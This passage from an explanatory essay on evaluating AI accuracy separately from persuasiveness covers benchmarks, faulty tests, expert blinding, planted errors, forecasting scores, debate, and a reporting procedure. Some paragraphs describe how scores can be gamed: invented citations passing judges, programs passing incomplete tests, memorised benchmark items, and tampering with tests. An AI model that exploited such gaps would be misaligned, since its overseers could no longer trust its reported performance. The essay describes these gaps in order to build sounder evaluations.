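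Evaluators usually need to check longer answers claim by claim, as in the studies of political persuasion. The percentage of accurate claims is easy to misread, because a model that makes only one safe claim scores 100%. Evaluators should also report how many claims the model made and whether it left out anything important. In one test of legal work, Artificial Analysis checks each document against the case files and gives no credit to any that contains a serious hallucination, however good the rest is.

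Another of its tests, AA-Briefcase, sets office tasks such as writing reports. The judges see the finished work but not the sources it cites, and are told to check whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed". An invented reference could pass that check, so for citations the test measures how credible they look. Some errors will still lower the score, because the judges also look for particular content.

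Running a program is better evidence of whether it works than reading it, because neat code can sway a reader but doesn't affect the test results. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets tasks in software and system administration, counts a task as solved only if every test passes. The tests run separately from the model's workspace, which makes them harder to tamper with. But a faulty test can fail a correct program or pass an incorrect one. If a task asks for a warning when a file is missing, and the hidden test looks for one exact wording, a correct program that words the warning differently will fail. If the tests for a sorting program never include repeated numbers, a program that deletes repeats will pass.

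In February 2026, OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real software problems, had lost its value, according to the September 2026 page on the benchmark by Epoch AI, a research group. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems in training. A score can therefore understate a model's ability because of faulty tests and overstate it because of memorisation, and the total doesn't show how large either effect was.

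FrontierCode 2.0 tries to avoid this by measuring whether a project's maintainers would accept the change. It combines hidden tests with a list of requirements, and an attempt scores zero if it fails an essential requirement or if a scanner finds that the model looked up the solution. This covers more of what makes a program good than tests alone. But a language model judges whether the program meets some of the requirements, so the scores can still be affected by the weaknesses of model judges.

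Machine-checked proof gives the strongest assurance of accuracy. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that month, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. On 21 November, after several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein describes further computer checks that confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November.

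Reading the original's 17 million lines at one line a second, without a break, would take more than six months. Nobody needed to find it persuasive, but people still had to confirm that the statement at the end was the Riemann hypothesis. A careless author can prove something other than what she intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers. But checking a short statement is still far easier than checking the whole proof.

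The method's main limit is that it works only for claims people can state formally. No one can write a Lean proof that a drug is safe in pregnancy, because that depends on what happens to patients.

### Questions without an answer key

Many useful questions have no recorded answer, such as whether a business plan is sound or a new medical argument holds up. An easy first check is to ask the question in several ways. One test in a set from Artificial Analysis checks whether a model's decision stays the same when the options are reordered or reworded, or when the question is negated. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but a model may also repeat the same misconception every time.

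**Blinded experts** judge answers without knowing who or what wrote them. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues took 195 medical questions that doctors had answered on a public forum, had ChatGPT answer them, and showed both sets of answers to health professionals. The professionals preferred the chatbot's answers in 78.6% of 585 judgments. Blinding prevented them from favouring doctors as a group, but it couldn't hide differences in style, such as the chatbot's average length of 211 words compared with the doctors' 52. The professionals also rated overall quality and empathy rather than checking each statement.

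Experts give better evidence of accuracy when they have to name specific errors and look things up, as the jury did when it marked the Polish legal exam. They can also write down in advance what a good answer must contain. OpenAI's HealthBench test uses criteria that doctors wrote for 5,000 health conversations, and Artificial Analysis adjusts its scores for length. These methods reduce the effect of style on the scores, but a model applies the criteria, and the doctors may not have thought of every mistake.

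Planting errors in a text lets us measure how many a judge misses. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues inserted eight weaknesses into a medical paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a review found two on average. Hiding who had written the paper from some reviewers removed one kind of bias but made no difference to how many weaknesses they found.

An evaluator can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose reviewers find 30 real errors and 12 of 20 planted ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers caught about 60% of both, so there were about 50 real errors, of which about 20 remain. The estimate is too low if real errors are harder to spot, which is likely with a persuasive model because its errors survived by looking right.

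In 2024, researchers at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code, using programs into which people had inserted subtle bugs. The model caught more bugs than the paid reviewers, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist. A critic that objects to everything would find every planted error, so evaluators have to count false alarms too.

**Forecasts** have no answer key when the model makes them but acquire one later. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70%:

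0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

If she says 100% to sound more convincing, she can expect 0.30. The score therefore rewards stating the probability she actually believes.

Philip Tetlock collected predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts over about two decades. He found that the experts most in demand with the media were more overconfident than less famous ones. In 2024, Ezra Karger and colleagues launched ForecastBench, which tests language models on events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have memorised the answers. In its first results, expert human forecasters beat the best model, though the models tested are now long out of date.

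A forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known, so one about 2040 can't help anyone choose a model today. A single result is also weak evidence, because forecasts made with 90% confidence should fail one time in ten. A correct forecast also doesn't prove that the reasons behind it were sound.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed **debate** in 2018 as a way to use one persuasive model to check another. Two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

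Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 by asking judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without one. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, whereas in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, where only one model argued, greater persuasiveness made people worse at spotting errors.

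The conditions favoured debate, though, because one debater always defended the correct answer and a program checked that quotations came from the story. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks that year, debate worked better than advice from a single model. But on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, it didn't consistently improve on letting the judge answer alone. Debate also helps little if neither side defends the truth. In Tisias' version of the robbery, both men lied, so a juror who weighed their arguments carefully could still have wrongly believed there was an accomplice.

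### Reporting the results side by side

An evaluator can keep accuracy and persuasiveness apart by measuring both on the same answers:

1. Choose the questions, the method of checking and the penalty for a wrong answer before seeing any output, and include the penalty in the instructions.
2. Check the answers against the key, a source or a test. If people do this, hide which system wrote each answer and put all the answers in the same plain format.
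3. Report how many answers were right, partly right, wrong and withheld, as well as any combined score. Anyone who prefers a different penalty can then work out their own.
4. Show the answers in their original form to other people, who don't have the key, and record whether they accept each one. If the aim is to measure changes of opinion, ask before and after, and include a control group.
5. Report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers, and give the number of answers behind each percentage.

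Suppose readers accept 63 of System A's 70 right answers and 21 of its 30 wrong ones. They accept 52 of System B's 65 right answers and 2 of its 5 wrong ones. A is more persuasive, with 84 accepted answers to B's 54. But only 75% of A's accepted answers are right, compared with 96% of B's. B gives only five wrong answers, so the evaluator would need a longer test to estimate how often its mistakes convince people.
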